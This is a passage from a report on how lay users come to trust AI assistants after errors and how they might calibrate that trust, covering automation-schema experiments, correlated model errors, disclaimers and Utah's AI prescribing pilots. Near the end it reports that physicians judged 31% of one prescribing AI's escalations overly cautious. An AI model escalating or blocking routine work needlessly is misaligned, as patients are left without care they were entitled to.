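The chatbots compared may also have been too similar to reveal much. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.66 for the warm one. The least human-like chatbot in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second experiment still held a fluent conversation in the user's own language. If fluent conversation makes people trust an assistant, it would have raised trust in both groups of each experiment, and comparing the groups would show almost none of that effect.

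## Whether human-like cues have replaced the expectation of perfect automation

Suppose the woman learns from a housing charity that the assistant was wrong about her deposit. She would probably throw away a pocket calculator that got one sum wrong, and people with a perfect automation schema treat machines in much the same way. But users may have come to treat assistants more like a well-read friend, whom she would probably keep consulting after one piece of bad advice.

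### Students and the camouflaged soldier

A schema is a set of expectations that someone brings to a new situation. The idea of a perfect automation schema comes from several experiments at Cameron University in Oklahoma, in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Each photograph appeared for about three quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier. The students had help from a program that, the researchers told them, detected contrasts that suggested a person.

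In an experiment in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), researchers asked students to predict how well their aid would do before they worked with it. Some students expected help from a program and others from a previous participant, and the researchers warned both groups that their aid was not perfect. The students predicted an average of about 14 errors in 200 photographs from the program (93% correct) and 46 from the person (77% correct).

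In three experiments with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) compared what people said about their aids with what they did. In questionnaires, the students favoured automated aids over human ones. In the task, however, they were more likely to under-rely on an automated aid, which the researchers called disuse. The researchers explained this by assuming that people have a perfect automation schema. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) spell out this reasoning in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*. People know that they make mistakes themselves but expect machines to work perfectly, so they lose more trust in a machine than in a person after an error.

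The schema was therefore inferred from a mismatch, and people can have other reasons for ignoring a good aid. In related experiments that the 2001 report describes, students classified 200 photographs, seeing the program's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own decisions or the program's. Even among students who had learned that the program did far better than they had, 81% chose their own. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the program less than themselves, but others felt they ought to rely on themselves. One wrote that being paid for their own performance seemed "more 'fair'".

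Over-reliance was the bigger problem when students saw the program's verdict before deciding. They made an error on 27% of the photographs that the program got wrong and 13% of those it got right. Lay users are usually in this position, because they ask the assistant before they have an answer of their own. The students who ignored the program could use their own judgment, but if the woman stops trusting the assistant about her deposit, she has to find somebody else to ask.

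### What happens after a visible error

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three later studies with the soldier photographs. Students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve trust.

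The explanation therefore kept trust from collapsing but did not make it accurate. Something similar may happen with assistants. Many users have heard that assistants sometimes invent facts, and the Edinburgh students in the survey described earlier trusted ChatGPT least with references. A user who can already explain such errors may keep trusting the assistant after she finds one. If so, people could forgive assistants for a reason unrelated to warmth, names or small talk.

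Visible failures did not always change people's behaviour, even in the early research. The 2001 report summarises experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and one subsystem failed periodically. Participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure. They may have trusted the automation less and kept using it, but their behaviour does not suggest that they sharply rejected it after it failed.

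### High expectations and all-or-none thinking

The perfect automation schema combines a belief about how well machines perform with a reaction to their failures. Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, built a questionnaire to measure the two parts separately. One scale measured high expectations of automation, and the other measured all-or-none thinking, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes as the belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all.

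In two studies, people filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. Their scores for high expectations and all-or-none thinking were only weakly related. People who scored higher on all-or-none thinking tended to lose more trust after the aid made errors, but high expectations were not significantly linked to the loss. Huber and colleagues concluded that all-or-none thinking may be the better measure of the schema.

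Two people with the same high expectations of an aid can react very differently to a single error. Suppose both expect it to be right 97.5% of the time. The first thinks there is a 95% chance that the aid is perfect and a 5% chance that it is broken and no better than a coin toss. One error rules out a perfect aid, so her estimate drops to 50%. The second treats her estimate as if it rested on 40 earlier answers, 39 of them right. One wrong answer makes that 39 out of 41, so her estimate drops only to about 95%.

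Evidence that people expect less of assistants is therefore not evidence that they forgive errors more, or vice versa. The questionnaire results also identify who loses the most trust, but they don't measure how many people think in all-or-none terms. Most people could be quite tolerant even if all-or-none thinking is strongly linked to lost trust.

### Comparing machines with experts and novices

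More recent experiments have found little evidence of the schema. In late 2020 and early 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, Rieger and colleagues ran three experiments in which people made ten decisions with the help of an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague. The recommendations were the same, and only the description of the advisor differed. The tasks were assessing loan applications, estimating how much of a simulated X-ray image was suspiciously bright, and estimating how much of a chemical container's contents was reactive.

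The researchers told all participants that their advisor was more than 90% reliable. Half received ten correct recommendations. For the other half, the seventh was obviously wrong, such as recommending a full loan for someone with no job and large debts. The table shows participants' average trust at the end, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | People | Human colleague | AI | Decision support system |
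|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 281 | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 268 | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical containers | 274 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

People trusted the colleague most in every task. The error lowered trust during the X-ray and chemical tasks, and probably slightly during the loan task, but people were no more lenient towards the colleague than towards either machine. They were also far from expecting perfection, and judged their advisors to be right about 75% to 85% of the time, depending on the task, when the true figure was 90% or 100%.

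These experiments could have missed a brief collapse of trust, because people gave their ratings only after three more correct recommendations. About one in six of the people who saw the obviously wrong recommendation copied it exactly. The researchers excluded these 77 people because they could not tell excessive trust from inattention. Some of the most trusting participants may therefore be missing from the results, and even an error designed to be obvious can go unnoticed.

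*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, a 2023 study by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, addresses the first of these weaknesses. Participants did a simulated X-ray task with an advisor described as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then contained errors, then was perfect again. Trust grew, fell and recovered, and the advisors did not differ in how far people forgave them. Overall, people trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice.

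This ordering helps reconcile the new results with the old ones. The human aid in the soldier experiment on expectations was a previous participant with no more training than the students, so it made sense to expect more of the program. The human in the 2022 experiments was an experienced colleague. People who rank a machine above a novice and below an expert would produce both results. The same ranking would explain why participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments relied more on a language model than on another person who had taken the same quiz.

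Rieger and colleagues call the newer pattern an imperfect automation schema. The name slightly overstates the evidence, because nobody repeated the soldier experiments to check whether people's expectations had changed since 2002. The result still matters for assistants, because neither the AI nor the decision support system held a conversation, and the researchers described both in technical terms. If people did not expect perfection even from these systems, human-like cues cannot be what ended that expectation.

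### The replacement claim

The idea that human-like cues have displaced the schema can be set out as an argument:

1. Users of earlier automation expected machines to be almost perfect and did not forgive their errors.
2. Human-like cues make people treat an assistant as a person.
3. People expect other people to make mistakes, and forgive them.
4. Therefore users of assistants expect less of them than users expected of earlier automation, and forgive them more.

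The experiments at Cameron University only partly support the opening premise. Students expected 93% accuracy, and an explanation was enough to preserve their trust after errors. The orange juice experiments and the later X-ray studies suggest that many people were more tolerant than the premise implies.

On the second premise, people do apply some social rules to machines, as Nass and Moon argued, but someone can be polite to an assistant without lowering her estimate of how often it is right. The argument also doesn't establish what kind of person she takes the assistant for. If a name and a confident manner make it seem like a pharmacist, human-like cues could raise her expectations.

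The third premise has the same gap. In the 2023 experiment, people trusted an expert and a novice to very different degrees, but forgave neither more readily than the AI. Outside the laboratory, forgiveness probably also depends on what went wrong and how the person responds. More patients would forgive a pharmacist who noticed a mistake and rang them about it than one who denied it.

The first half of the conclusion looks wrong on current evidence. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people relied heavily on language models from the start. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that a more human-like design did not significantly change how competent a chatbot seemed. The idea that people forgive human-like assistants is more plausible, and researchers have tested it as "trust resilience".

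### Trust resilience

Trust resilience is how well trust holds up when an advisor starts making errors. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and gradually made the advice less reliable. Across three experiments, trust was more resilient when the advisor was more human-like. The difference was larger when people were more uncertain, which suggests it might be especially large for lay users.

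When the researchers had the advisors try to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared. People might therefore forgive a plain text assistant that apologises well as readily as one with a name and a face. This is evidence against the importance of names and faces, but not against the claim that human-like cues have replaced the expectation of perfect automation, because an apology is also a human-like cue.

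Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tried to replicate this work with a vocabulary task. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, first alone and then with a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer. Each participant worked with all four. The recommendations were always right at first, then right 67.5% of the time, then half the time, and finally never. Trust fell differently for different advisors, but there was little evidence of resilience for any.

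The vocabulary task resembles lay use of an assistant more than most tasks do, because people who don't know a language can seldom tell whether a translation is right. But if the researchers divided the words evenly, each person saw only six words from each advisor at each level of accuracy, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. People may also have treated the four advisors as one test because they met them all in one session. The failed replication is a reason to doubt that resilience is large and general, but it is not strong evidence that resilience doesn't exist.

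In both studies, moreover, resilience would have been a mistake, because the advice was getting worse. When an advisor goes from always right to always wrong, the user who gives up on it soonest does best. Resilience helps when errors are rare and the advisor is still better than the alternatives. For example, a tenant overreacts if one bad answer leads them to abandon an assistant that is right 90% of the time and rely on a neighbour who is right 60% of the time.

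*Almost Human* predates conversational assistants based on language models. The more recent *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) examined what happens after a social chatbot gives people false information. People revised their beliefs as much when the chatbot corrected itself as when an outside source corrected it. Self-correction was also the only method that did not damage the chatbot's credibility. Some participants excused the chatbot as they might excuse a person, but others never fully regained their trust.

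A chatbot that corrects its own mistake is probably the closest match to the woman's imagined friend. But the correction shows that the chatbot can recognise the right answer, so people may keep trusting it because it seems competent. Self-correction also helps only with errors that the assistant detects. If it misses its error about the deposit, it won't apologise.

The type of mistake may matter as much as the assistant's manner. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, described earlier, parents lost more trust in a parenting chatbot after bizarre answers than after humanlike ones that were equally useless. People might therefore be unforgiving when a friendly assistant makes a bizarre mistake. No experiment discussed here has varied both the assistant's friendliness and how humanlike its mistakes are.

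### If the schema survives but errors stay hidden

A rival explanation is that people still expect machines to be almost perfect, but lay users rarely notice errors, so their trust rarely collapses. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* applies the schema to ChatGPT, suggesting that people who know nothing about a system's performance commonly assume it is perfect, and that many early users trusted ChatGPT's output before its invented citations came to light. It adds that these users may have trusted ChatGPT because they had so much to gain from it. But trusting the output does not show that they expected perfection, since someone who expects 85% accuracy may also accept every answer.

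If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and a user discovers one in ten of its wrong answers, she sees an error in one answer out of 100. If she asks 20 questions a week, she has a 45% chance of seeing no error in the first four weeks (0.99⁸⁰), even though about eight of her 80 answers will have been wrong. A technician who learned the truth after every answer would have an 88% chance of seeing an error in the first week alone. The technician and the lay user could therefore hold the same schema and yet appear to have opposite attitudes to machines, because most of the errors are hidden from her.

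Over a longer period, the same arithmetic counts against this explanation. After six months and 520 questions, the lay user has a 99.5% chance of having seen at least one error. If a single error were enough to destroy trust, few regular users would still trust their assistants by then. Yet ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users more than two years after its release. Many of these users were new, and continued use does not prove continued trust, but use on this scale is hard to reconcile with the idea that users widely expect perfection and lose trust after one error.

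Feedback experiments give this account mixed support. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an advisor's record affected reliance only when people received feedback, as the account predicts. A mixed record also reduced the AI advisor's persuasiveness far more than the human advisors'. This looks like the harsher judgment of machines that the schema predicts, although the human advisors were less persuasive to begin with. But reliance did not collapse in one experiment, where most students followed an AI advisor that they had just seen fail every time.

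### If signs of competence do the work

Another rival explanation is that people trust an advisor, human or machine, according to how capable it seems, so human-like cues matter only if they change that impression. Two findings support this explanation: Kadambi and colleagues found that competence affected trust far more than warmth did, and Reani and colleagues found that the human-like cues they tested had no significant effect on trust. The ranking of expert, AI and novice in the X-ray task also fits this explanation.

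*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* separated human-likeness from useful information more cleanly than most experiments. Students identified ships through a simulated periscope with the help of a program called SAM, which was right half the time. SAM appeared as a humanoid robot or a camera lens, and spoke in one of three ways:

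- In a monotone.
- With rising and falling tones at random.
- With a falling tone for advice that was right and a rising, questioning tone for the part of any advice that was wrong.

Random tones made SAM seem more human than the monotone did, but the students were no better at telling good advice from bad. Their average d′, which measures this ability, was 2.16 with random tones, 2.06 with the monotone and 4.54 with meaningful tones. Meaningful tones also raised scores on a trust questionnaire above those for the monotone, but there was no good evidence that random tones did. The students therefore benefited from a human way of speaking only when it carried information about the answer.

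The size of the gain depends on an unrealistically good signal. SAM's tone identified every error, and the students had practised recognising it. No user of an assistant can count on either. The test of appearance was also weak, because students who saw the robot did not rate SAM as more human than students who saw the lens did. Average trust was 4.93 out of 7 in both groups.

Other research is less favourable to the competence account. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had people decide, with advice from a robot, whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians. People trusted the most human-like virtual robot modestly more than the least human-like one, but whether a robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference. An older meta-analysis of 25 studies, summarised in the periscope paper, also found that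 human-like faces raised trust slightly, accounting for about 2% of the variation.

A 2026 review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found only a handful of relevant experiments, with mixed results. In one, presenting an advisor as human had an effect on whether people accepted its advice, but the effect appeared only after the researchers controlled for how competent the advisor seemed. In another, competence raised trust more than warmth did when the chatbot was machine-like, but warmth raised it more when the chatbot was human-like. If that second result holds, a competence-based account of trust may fit older automation better than it fits AI assistants.

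### What each account predicts

The three accounts agree about some things, which limits how far everyday behaviour can help to choose between them.

| Situation | Human-like cues replaced the schema | The schema survives, but errors are hidden | Signs of competence do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial trust | Moderate, as in an ordinary person | Very high | As high as the assistant seems capable |
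| After a seen error | A small fall | A sharp fall | A fall that depends on what the error suggests about ability |
| After an unseen error | No fall | No fall | No fall |
| After removing the cues | Higher initial trust and a sharper fall after errors | No change | Little change, unless the assistant seems less capable |

All three accounts predict that an unnoticed error does not change trust. A lay user who keeps trusting an assistant that is often wrong may be forgiving, expect perfection, or simply think it capable. Researchers cannot use surveys of trust to distinguish these possibilities unless they also know which errors people have noticed.

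People rely on assistants heavily from the start, which counts against the claim that human-like cues have replaced the expectation of perfect automation. This early reliance does not clearly favour either rival account. The participants who underestimated nearly perfect advisors in the 2022 experiments were not assuming perfection, but they were not using conversational assistants either. Kadambi and colleagues' results fit the competence account better.

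The evidence is more evenly divided on how people react to errors they see. The 2003 soldier studies found the sharp loss of trust that the schema predicts, *Almost Human* found that human-like cues protected trust, as the replacement claim predicts, and the 2023 X-ray experiment found a similar, reversible loss for every kind of advisor. The X-ray result deserves somewhat more weight here because the experiment compared an AI with both experts and novices. But its human advisors were only descriptions on a screen, and its AI did not converse, so it could not test whether a friendly manner makes people more forgiving of an assistant's errors.

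Experiments that added or removed human-like cues have mostly found small or no effects on overall trust. This is consistent with both rival explanations and counts somewhat against the replacement claim. But the claim's most distinctive prediction is about how trust changes after an error, which most of these experiments did not measure. *Almost Human* did measure it and found an effect, while the vocabulary experiment found little.

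On balance, the competence account explains the most, provided we add that lay users seldom see errors that would change their view of an assistant's competence. Hidden errors matter whether or not users expect perfection. There is little evidence that people now expect less of assistants because of their human-like manner. It is still unclear whether that manner makes people more forgiving, though apologies and self-corrections might do so even if names and avatars do not.

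### The missing experiment

We found no study that varies human-likeness, error visibility and user expertise together. Reani and colleagues came fairly close. They varied human-like cues and measured people's knowledge of finance, but their chatbot made no visible errors. Jones and colleagues varied feedback and compared an AI with human advisors, but they did not vary the AI's manner or compare experts with lay people.

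Such an experiment could give pharmacists and lay people the same answers about medicines, some of them wrong. Half the answers would come from a warm assistant with a name and half from a plain one. The researchers would tell some participants about each error as it occurred and others only at the end, and record which later answers people acted on.

If human-like cues had replaced the expectation of perfect automation, revealed errors would reduce reliance on the plain assistant more than on the warm one. If the expectation survived, reliance on both would fall sharply among everyone who learned of the errors. It would also fall among pharmacists who received no feedback, since they could spot many of the errors themselves. If reliance depended mainly on how competent the assistant seemed, it would fall by about the same amount for both, and confusing two common drugs would reduce it more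 than a slip about a rare one. Adding the questionnaire on all-or-none thinking would show whether such thinking still predicts who loses the most trust.

Nobody has run this experiment, probably because it would need so many people. Suppose each person made one decision and about half of them followed the advice. Researchers would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting that revealed errors reduce reliance on the plain assistant by 10 percentage points more than on the warm one. They would need about 12,500, half of them pharmacists, for the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference between pharmacists and lay people in that extra reduction. Having each person make several decisions would lower these numbers, but people would then see more than one error, and the experiment would no longer isolate the effect of a single error.

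## Ways to calibrate trust without expertise

Whichever account of trust is right, the woman still has to decide what to do about her deposit. She can check the assistant's answer herself, pay someone else to check it, or use a service that an institution has already tested. Each option takes someone's time or money, so it helps to know when checking is worthwhile.

### When a check pays

Suppose she will act on an answer unless a check reveals an error. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *L* the loss if she follows a wrong one, *d* the chance that the check catches an error, and *c* the cost of the check. The check pays when

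*d*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

The left-hand side is the average loss that the check prevents. If the answer has a 95% chance of being right and a mistake would cost £2,000, acting without a check costs her £100 on average. Rereading the answer might catch one error in 20, which would save £5, so it isn't worth doing if it takes £10 worth of her time. A lawyer who would catch nine errors in ten saves £90, which is more than the £60 fee.

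The lawyer is worth the fee only if the answer has less than about a 96.7% chance of being right. If the woman is 99% confident when she should be 95%, she will value the lawyer's check at £18 and skip it, which leaves her £30 worse off on average.

The rule assumes that she can avoid the whole loss once she knows about the error. It also leaves out false alarms. If a lawyer talked her out of one right answer in ten, each worth £300 to her, the loss would cancel almost all of the £30 gain. *d* is usually the hardest number to estimate, because a lay user rarely knows how many errors her own checks would catch.

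### Asking the same assistant again

Asking the question again takes a minute. A fresh conversation works better because a model tends to produce reasons that fit an answer it has already given.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. On questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. Its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, so getting the same answer repeatedly was weak evidence that it was correct.

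These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for a consistent answer, which would raise the woman's confidence from 80% to only 82%. An inconsistent answer would lower it to about 70%. She would learn even less by asking twice instead of 50 times. A consistent answer should therefore reassure her very little, though an inconsistent one is still a useful warning.

Consistency was a somewhat better guide on competition mathematics, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers could vary more. These models date from 2025 and the questions were hard, so current assistants will make fewer such errors. But asking again can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

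Having a model grade its own work seems no better. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave several systems the same 12 candidate solutions to each of 30 competition problems. A model that scored its own solutions picked the right answer to 9 problems. Its most common answer was right on 11, and the majority choice of four models from different developers was right on 17.

### Asking a second assistant

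A second assistant can catch errors that the first makes consistently, if it doesn't share them. Suppose the odds that the first answer is right are 4 to 1, and the second assistant would agree with a right answer 80% of the time. If it would repeat a wrong answer only 10% of the time, agreement raises the odds eightfold, to 32 to 1. If the assistants share many errors, and the second would repeat a wrong answer 60% of the time, agreement raises the odds to only about 5.3 to 1.

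| Chance of repeating a wrong answer | Confidence if they agree | Confidence if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 47% |
| 30% | 91% | 53% |
| 60% | 84% | 67% |

At 97%, the lawyer's check on a £2,000 question would be worth about £55, so she would skip it. At 84%, it would be worth about £284. If she wrongly assumes that the assistants' errors are unrelated, she could decide not to see the lawyer because of the second opinion, and end up worse off than if she hadn't sought one.

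*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched about 33% and 13% of the time. But these figures leave out questions that only one model got wrong. If a second assistant correctly answers half of the questions the first got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the rest, it repeats 30% of the first one's wrong answers.

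Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models and did count those cases. They calculated how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer, out of all the questions that at least one of them got wrong. For four pairs on GPQA Diamond, chosen to show the range, the figure ran from 2% to 47%. If the two models in a pair were equally accurate, one would repeat at most about 4% of the other's wrong answers at the low end and 63% at the high end. So both 10% and 60% are realistic, depending on which two assistants she uses.

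Tieman and Markou also found that models whose writing had fewer patterns in common tended to share fewer errors, even after controlling for their accuracy and the meaning of what they wrote. The rank correlation was modest (−0.22), and ordinary users couldn't measure it, but someone could publish a list of assistants that make unusually different mistakes.

Asking several leading assistants the same question provides less evidence than the number of answers suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six leading models acting as judges gave about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Adding five models with downloadable weights raised this to 3.8, because the two groups shared few errors. A weaker but different model may therefore give a better second opinion than another leading one, although it will also raise more false alarms.

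How often models share a wrong answer also depends on the subject. The four models in Liu's panel never all gave the same wrong answer on the competition problems, but they did on 3% of the GPQA questions and 14% of the questions in a broad knowledge test. Most questions about tenancy or medicines are probably more like the knowledge test than competition mathematics.

People are not naturally good at allowing for errors that sources share. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people relied more on an AI when the parts of its advice that came from different kinds of data agreed, although agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. The paper cites earlier work in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation even after hearing that only independent support should count. It also cites an experiment in which a disagreeing second opinion made people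 rely less on an AI whether or not the AI was right.

A developer could automate the comparison. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes running an answer through a second model and measuring how unlikely the answer is under that model. The developer could then flag or withhold very unlikely answers. Users would not have to ask twice, but the check would still miss errors that both models share.

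### Opening the sources

When Theta, the fictional assistant, was wrong, people who opened a source were right about 13 percentage points more often than people who had sources but opened none. If opening the source caused the whole difference, *d* would be about 0.13, and the check would save £13 on the £2,000 question. That would justify spending a few minutes reading the source, but not an afternoon.

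How people read the sources matters more than how many they open. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but opening more web pages did not predict better answers. Participants mainly looked for agreement between sources, and they compared everything with the chatbot's answer because they had seen it first. It might help to look up the question before reading the assistant's answer, or at least to search for the question ("who pays for repainting") rather than a particular answer ("landlord cannot charge for repainting").

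People also tend to check answers they already doubt. One participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A user who checks only when she is suspicious will miss convincing errors. She would do better to check based on the stakes, for example by opening the sources whenever a mistake could cost more than £200.

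### Testing the assistant with something she knows

One participant in Bean and colleagues' study withheld some information to test the model's suggestions against it. The woman could do the same by asking what might be causing her headaches without mentioning that bright light makes them worse. If the assistant suggests migraine and asks whether light bothers her, the fact she held back supports the suggestion. She should then mention it and anything else relevant, because an answer based on incomplete information may be wrong for her. It would be unwise to withhold a fact that affects safety, such as kidney disease, even briefly if she might forget to add it.

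She can also ask the assistant a question that a pharmacist has already answered for her. Suppose she thinks the assistant is right about medicines either 95% or 70% of the time, and that both rates are equally likely. A right answer raises the chance of the 95% rate only from 50% to 58%, which means little, but a wrong answer lowers it to 14%, which should worry her.

There is hardly any evidence about how well lay users carry out such tests. The tests probably work best for people who know a few relevant facts well, such as a patient who has had the same illness for years.

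### Running the result and taking small steps

The script for sorting photographs allows a much better test. She can copy the folder, run the script on the copy and count the files before and after. If 4,000 photographs go in and 3,990 come out, the script has lost ten, which she can see without knowing how to program. The test will catch more if the folder contains awkward cases, such as two photographs with the same name. She could ask the assistant to suggest some, though it may miss the same case it missed when it wrote the script.

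Working on a copy or taking a smaller first step also reduces *L*, the possible loss, which helps even when she has no good way of finding errors. For example, she could ask the landlord for an itemised list of deductions before accusing him of breaking the law. If that cuts the possible loss from £2,000 to £200, a 5% chance of error costs her only £10 on average, so a check that costs more than £10 isn't worth doing.

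Acting on an assistant's advice in small steps helps a tenant only if she discovers an error while she can still undo its effects. She may be unable to withdraw a letter that concedes a point, and a legal deadline may pass while she waits for the landlord's list. Small steps also do little about answers that are too cautious. If the assistant wrongly tells her that she has no claim, doing nothing feels safe and reversible.

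### Disclaimers

The simplest way for developers to try to make users more careful is a general warning. In January 2026, a notice under ChatGPT's replies said that ChatGPT could make mistakes and suggested checking important information. A notice that appears under every answer, right or wrong, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can correct a user's overall confidence but cannot help her pick out the wrong answers. Wording that matched the model's confidence in each answer could do both.

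Warning people about a chatbot's reliability may have only a tiny overall effect on their trust. In a German experiment published in 2026, 508 adults saw a chatbot's conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

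More than half of the participants wrongly answered a question about whether they had received the warning. Excluding them still produced no significant effect, but it also more than halved the sample. Participants only rated someone else's conversation with the chatbot, and the chatbot's advice was correct, so lower trust would not clearly have meant better calibration. A fairer test of disclaimers would mix right and wrong answers and record what people did with them.

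In a second experiment with 1,059 people, the same researchers attributed the information to either the chatbot or a scientist. People rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. Naming an expert who has checked an answer might therefore affect users more than warning them that nobody has, but the researchers did not test this directly.

### Delay and forced reflection

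A more demanding approach makes people think before they accept an answer. Designers can delay the answer, ask users for their own view first, or have them read the source before the assistant's summary. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews research on how people respond to AI errors, includes an experiment on problems from the American law school admission test. One version of the advice only implied an answer, so people had to work out which one it supported.

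Reflection can help lay users only with errors they can see. A perfectly attentive reader could have caught about a quarter of Theta's errors by noticing contradictions in its explanations, but people rejected only about 3% of the wrong answers because of them. If reflection enabled people to catch the full quarter, it would be worth about £22 on the £2,000 question.

A minute's thought is easily worthwhile when the stakes are high, but delaying every answer would slow down the many requests where little is at stake. People might learn to click through the delay, as they do with other prompts. Asking users for their own answer first could anchor them to a guess. It seems better to reserve these measures for answers that could do serious harm.

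### Training users

Training could provide the feedback that ordinary use lacks. A course might show people 50 answers about tenancy law, ask how confident they are in each, and then reveal which were wrong. But people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues learned less from an AI's record than they could have, so a course would probably also need to tell people the AI's accuracy figure.

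A course that only makes people more suspicious could do harm, because they would reject far more right answers than wrong ones from a reliable assistant. Trials of training should therefore report separately how it changes people's acceptance of right answers and of wrong answers.

Some of what a course might teach is easier to build into the assistant. Breda and colleagues, for example, had SymptomAI ask users about their symptoms. Training also takes time, and lessons about a model's weaknesses go out of date when the developer replaces the model.

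### Published error rates

If error rates were published for each field, the woman could use them to choose her starting value of *p*. A rough estimate would be enough, because in the example she needs to know only whether the assistant is wrong more than 3.3% of the time, the rate above which the lawyer is worth paying. If a test of 1,000 tenancy questions found 5% of the answers wrong, the true rate for questions of that kind would probably lie between 4% and 6.5%, so she should see the lawyer.

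It is hard to make a test resemble a lay user's question. Experts tend to write complete, well-posed questions, and Bean and colleagues' participants did far worse with the models than the models did alone. To produce a useful error rate, experts would therefore need to grade lay users' own conversations, including both the answers and what the users decided to do. This would cost much more than a multiple-choice test and would need repeating for each country's law and each major update.

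Developers would also have a reason to train their assistants on the test questions. An independent body could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, which would add to the cost. Even a good error rate would be an average, so it would not help her tell which tenancy answers were wrong.

### Licensing and staged review in Utah

Patients can rely on a doctor's licence, and Utah is testing whether something similar can work for an AI that prescribes medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. This specialised service is much easier to test than a general-purpose assistant.

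According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that anything other than a topical treatment goes to the company's clinicians. Physicians supervise the AI less closely as the pilot goes on.

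| Stage | Patients | Physicians' part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The AI can move to the next stage only if it meets targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. The agreement target is fairly demanding, since an AI that physicians agreed with 90% of the time would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 cases. Meeting the safety target is weaker evidence, because seeing no serious events among 100 patients is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and seeing none among 500 is consistent with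 a rate of up to about 0.6%. This weakness matters less for acne creams than it would for heart drugs, because acne creams rarely do serious harm.

The stages also protect patients differently. Reviewing each prescription before it goes out can catch a mistake in time to protect the patient. Reviewing a 10% sample mainly lets the state estimate how often the AI is wrong, and most patients get no second opinion. In the checking rule's terms, the early reviews provide a high *d* for each patient, while the later ones mostly estimate *p*.

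Physician agreement is an imperfect measure of whether an AI is right, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has renewed existing prescriptions for common drugs, with physicians checking its decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two had approved 97% of the renewals. Only the second figure would have met the acne pilot's 95% target.

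Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's escalations to them overly cautious. Expert review can therefore reveal needless caution that patients would rarely discover themselves. However, the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review.

### Liability

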